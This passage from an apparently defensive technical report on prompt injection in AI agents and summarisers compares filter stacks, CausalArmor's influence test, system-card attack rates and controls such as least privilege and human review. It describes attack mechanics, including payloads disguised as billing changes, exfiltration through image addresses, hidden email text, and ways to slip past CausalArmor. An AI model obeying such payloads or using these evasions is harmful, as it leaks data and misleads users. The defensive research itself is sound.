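| Ordinary tasks completed | 80.0% | 77.5% | 5.0% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 63.8% | 75.0% | 7.1% |
| Fixed payloads that succeed | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive payloads that succeed | – | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| The same adaptive payloads with the defences off | – | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Adaptive payloads succeeded 8% of the time against the four defences, the same rate as against the pair. Each combination faced only 100 attacks, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and the test can't show which combination is safer. It does show that the 0.0% success rate for fixed payloads made the four defences look safer than they are.

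Combining delimiters with restricted tools also worked better than using either alone. Under attack, the agent completed about half of the users' tasks with either defence alone and three quarters with both. With both, it used 40% fewer tokens than with no defence.

In a smaller test, a language model had up to five attempts per task to get past each combination. It succeeded on one task in ten against the pair and the same share against the four defences. Many of its payloads looked like ordinary task data, such as changed billing details, rather than commands.

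### How one defence breaks another

Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that failed with all four defences in place together. Thirty failed because of how the defences interacted, six failed because of something a single defence also did when used alone, and the cause of the other two was unclear. Further experiments with several combinations of defences showed three ways they interfere with each other.

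One defence can remove information that a later step needs. In one task, the agent had to post an exact message in the channel with the most members. A paraphrasing defence reworded the message, so the agent posted the wrong text. The defence that checks tool calls also blocked the post, because it hadn't received the membership lists showing which channel was largest.

Running spotlighting before CommandSans made an agent copy a title incorrectly. The agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. CommandSans was set to skip text shorter than eight characters, but spotlighting added eight-character markers, which made the title long enough for CommandSans to clean. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, the title stayed intact.

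Defences that edit their input can change text that the pipeline needs intact. In one case, spotlighting put a marker in a file's ID number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, CommandSans deleted delimiters that a different defence had put around outside text, and only 18 of 26 tool results kept them. All 26 did once the software cleaned only the text between the delimiters and then put the delimiters back.

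The repair that helped the four-defence stack most was to record where each cleaned piece of text had come from and where it belonged in the tool's output. The agent then completed 35% of ordinary tasks, up from 5%, and fixed payloads still never succeeded. With no defence, however, it completed more than twice as many tasks.

The researchers turned their repairs into 11 rules and gave them to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used them to repair six new pairs of defences. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100% with the rules, but only to 85.4% when Codex had just the source code. Without the rules, Codex damaged a pair that had been working perfectly, reducing that pair's completion rate to 71.4%. These results cover only eight tasks per pair.

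A summarising pipeline can have the same conflicts even if it has no tools. If it datamarks a document before cleaning it, the sanitiser reads text with symbols between the words. If it adds delimiters first, the sanitiser may delete them. A sensible order is to remove hidden text, run the detector and the sanitiser, and mark what remains just before the main model reads it. The operator should then test the whole sequence on clean documents, because testing each filter separately would not reveal these failures.

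### Cleaning only when outside text takes over

Running a sanitiser on every document takes time and sometimes removes useful text. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) cleans text only when an agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a message, and outside text seems to have prompted the action.

To find the reason, the software estimates how likely the proposed action would be if part of the input were missing. For a part X, such as the user's request or one tool result, it calculates:

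influence(X) = [ln P(action | whole input) − ln P(action | input without X)] / number of tokens in the action

Suppose an agent has read an email and proposes a bank transfer, which takes 10 tokens to write. To use invented figures, the transfer has a probability of 0.5 given the whole input, 0.4 without the user's request and 0.001 without the email. The request's influence is then about 0.02 and the email's is about 0.62. The software cleans any outside text for which:

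influence(outside text) > influence(user's request) − τ

With the default τ of 0, the defence cleans text that has more influence than the user. A higher τ makes it clean more often. Commercial models usually don't output the probabilities it needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates them.

After cleaning the text, the software also erases the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the original. Otherwise, the agent may reread its earlier plan to obey the payload and carry it out. The average attack success rate was 0.29% with this step and 1.75% without it.

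The table shows results on AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. The last column gives the result for whichever of three fixed kinds of payload worked best.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per ordinary task (no defence = 1) | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 8.9% |
| PIGuard | 65.0% | 1.06 | 0.8% |
| PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.3% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

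CausalArmor was about as secure as PromptArmor, which checks every tool result, but it took less time and interfered less with ordinary work. Kim and colleagues also tested it in a simulated shop where the attacking model could read the conversation and overwrite product data. Attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The attacking model adapted its attacks to the conversation but apparently not to CausalArmor. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread a payload over several texts so that none has much influence, or practise on the smaller model. They advise operators to keep the smaller model's identity secret or change the model from time to time.

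They also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the suspicious text is absent, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is about 1.7%. The proof assumes the cleaning works. If part of a payload survives, γ can be negative and the limit may be too high to be useful.

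The test for influence doesn't work for summaries. A summary is supposed to depend mainly on the document, so the software would flag every document. An operator can still save time by running a slow sanitiser only on documents that a fast detector flags, but any payload the detector misses also skips the sanitiser.

### How well current models resist on their own

If a payload gets past the filters, the main model may still ignore it. AI companies publish *system cards* that describe a new model's safety tests, including how often it ignores such payloads. The table combines these figures with results from Google DeepMind's adaptive tests of Gemini 4 Argon.

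| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Browser agent in 129 environments | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards on | The same environments | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
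| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacks in 100 scenarios | Up to 150 per scenario | 13% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Gray Swan collected the attacks in contests earlier that year, so this was a static test. Against attacks from OpenAI's GPT-Red, the average success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI trains its models on attacks of that kind, so the Gray Swan result is more independent.

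VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.8 figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reported the Fable 5 figure from the June 2026 card. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), so these figures may understate how well its current models resist prompt injections.

Readers can't rank the companies from these rows, because the tests differ in task, attacker and number of attempts. Results for a single model can also vary widely between settings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards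 and 57.1% with them.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email agent succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, and both models are now old. But these tests measure what agents do, such as leaking data or making payments, so a model could score perfectly and still write a summary that favours whoever planted the payload. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

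### Limiting the damage when the model obeys

Suppose an accounts department uses a pipeline to summarise emails from suppliers, and the model follows injected instructions in one of them. The table lists controls that can still help.

| Control | Failure it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tools or secrets for the model that reads the email | Leaked data and unauthorised actions | The summary gives a false amount |
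| Fixed fields in the output | Extra text, such as a fake urgent request | A field contains a false value |
| No automatic loading of links or images | Data leaking when someone opens the summary | The reader believes a false sentence |
| Comparison with the email | Invented or altered names, dates and amounts | The summary leaves out a fact |
| Human review before a payment | Costly decisions based on a false summary | The reviewer reads only the summary |
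| Logs of failed attempts | Repeated attacks that nobody notices | The first attempt succeeds |

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier can't search the company's mailbox, so a model reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. Red Hat describes a similar rule by Tim Kellogg, under which no component should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The Grok assistant had all three when it leaked users' details while summarising a web page.

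A summariser always takes untrusted input and often reads confidential documents, so it should have no way to send anything out. The software around the model can save the summary. That software should also process each supplier's email in a separate request with no shared memory. Otherwise, an injection in one supplier's email could change the summary of a competitor's offer.

A form with fixed fields for the invoice number, amount and due date leaves little room for an attacker's message. But the model still fills in the form, and in the test on security logs, the best payload made it choose the wrong template 38% of the time. The operator can avoid some of this risk by leaving out fields such as the supplier's bank details, which the pipeline can take from the company's own records so that no email can change them. Red Hat also warns that payloads can make the model that reads outside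 text waste time and tokens, so each document needs a limit on both.

**Links and images.** When a program displays an image from the web, it sends a request to the server that hosts the image. A payload could make the model add an image from the attacker's server to the summary, with confidential details in the image's address. The server would receive those details as soon as someone opened the summary. Google lists removing suspicious web addresses among its defences for Gemini, along with cleaning Markdown, the simple formatting code that models often use. Translation software may have to keep a document's links, but it can show them as plain text so that nobody clicks them by accident.

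A program can check a summary against the original email by looking for each of the summary's names, dates and amounts in the email. It should search only the text that a reader would see. In Gibney's invoice email, the false amount was in the hidden text, so a search of all the extracted text would have found it, and the summary would have passed the check.

This control works better for translations than for summaries. Every sentence in a document should have a counterpart in the translation, so a program can match them up and report any that are missing. A summary is supposed to leave things out, and a program can't easily tell a reasonable omission from one an attacker wanted. A second language model could make that judgement, but it would have to read the same email, and the same payload might work on it too.

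**Human review.** OpenAI tested a policy that tells an agent when to ask for the user's approval. In difficult office tasks, the share of runs with harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were ambiguous but did not contain prompt injections, and the agent had to recognise when the policy applied. Ordinary code can require approval for every payment, so that the pipeline doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

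Reviewers who can't compare every summary with its source can check a random sample. If they check 5% of summaries and recognise every altered one they see, they have a 5% chance of catching a single altered summary and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. Sampling can reveal a campaign, but it offers little protection against one supplier who sends one payload. Someone should always read the original before making a decision that would be hard to reverse.

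Attackers usually have to refine their payloads, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early. He also suggests recording the model's full input and output. A summariser without tools has no failed tool calls, but its operator can record blocked documents, answers that don't fit the form, and amounts that don't match the source. If another language model summarises these logs for the security team, that model needs the same protection as the first.

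A false or slanted summary can still satisfy all of these controls. For example, it can follow the required format, contain no links and use only facts from the email, but leave out the most important fact.

### The evidence for limits outside the model

Several systems strictly limit what an agent can do. Progent checks each tool call against rules for what is allowed. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool can use it. Ordinary code runs these checks, so persuasive wording in a payload can't override them.

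Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for such systems comes mainly from static tests, and that many filters did well on these tests before adaptive attacks defeated them. Some designers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has run a standard, independent adaptive test on all of them. Narisetty and colleagues think fixed rules may be harder to defeat than detectors, but consider this unproven.

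In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, as the agent, Progent cut the average success rate of fixed payloads from 25.8% to 4.2%. A payload written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time, so adapting it did not help the attacker. The test used only one adaptive template and a weak model, and it did not include payloads optimised with access to the model's internals.

Strict limits can also make an agent complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent with CaMeL made no changes to outside systems while under attack, but it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks and used almost five times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. CaMeL's designers had reported much better results with a different model, which completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

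These systems also need correct information about who wrote each piece of text. They generally trust whatever the user enters. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the request box instead of uploading it as a document, the software will treat the supplier's words as the employee's own.
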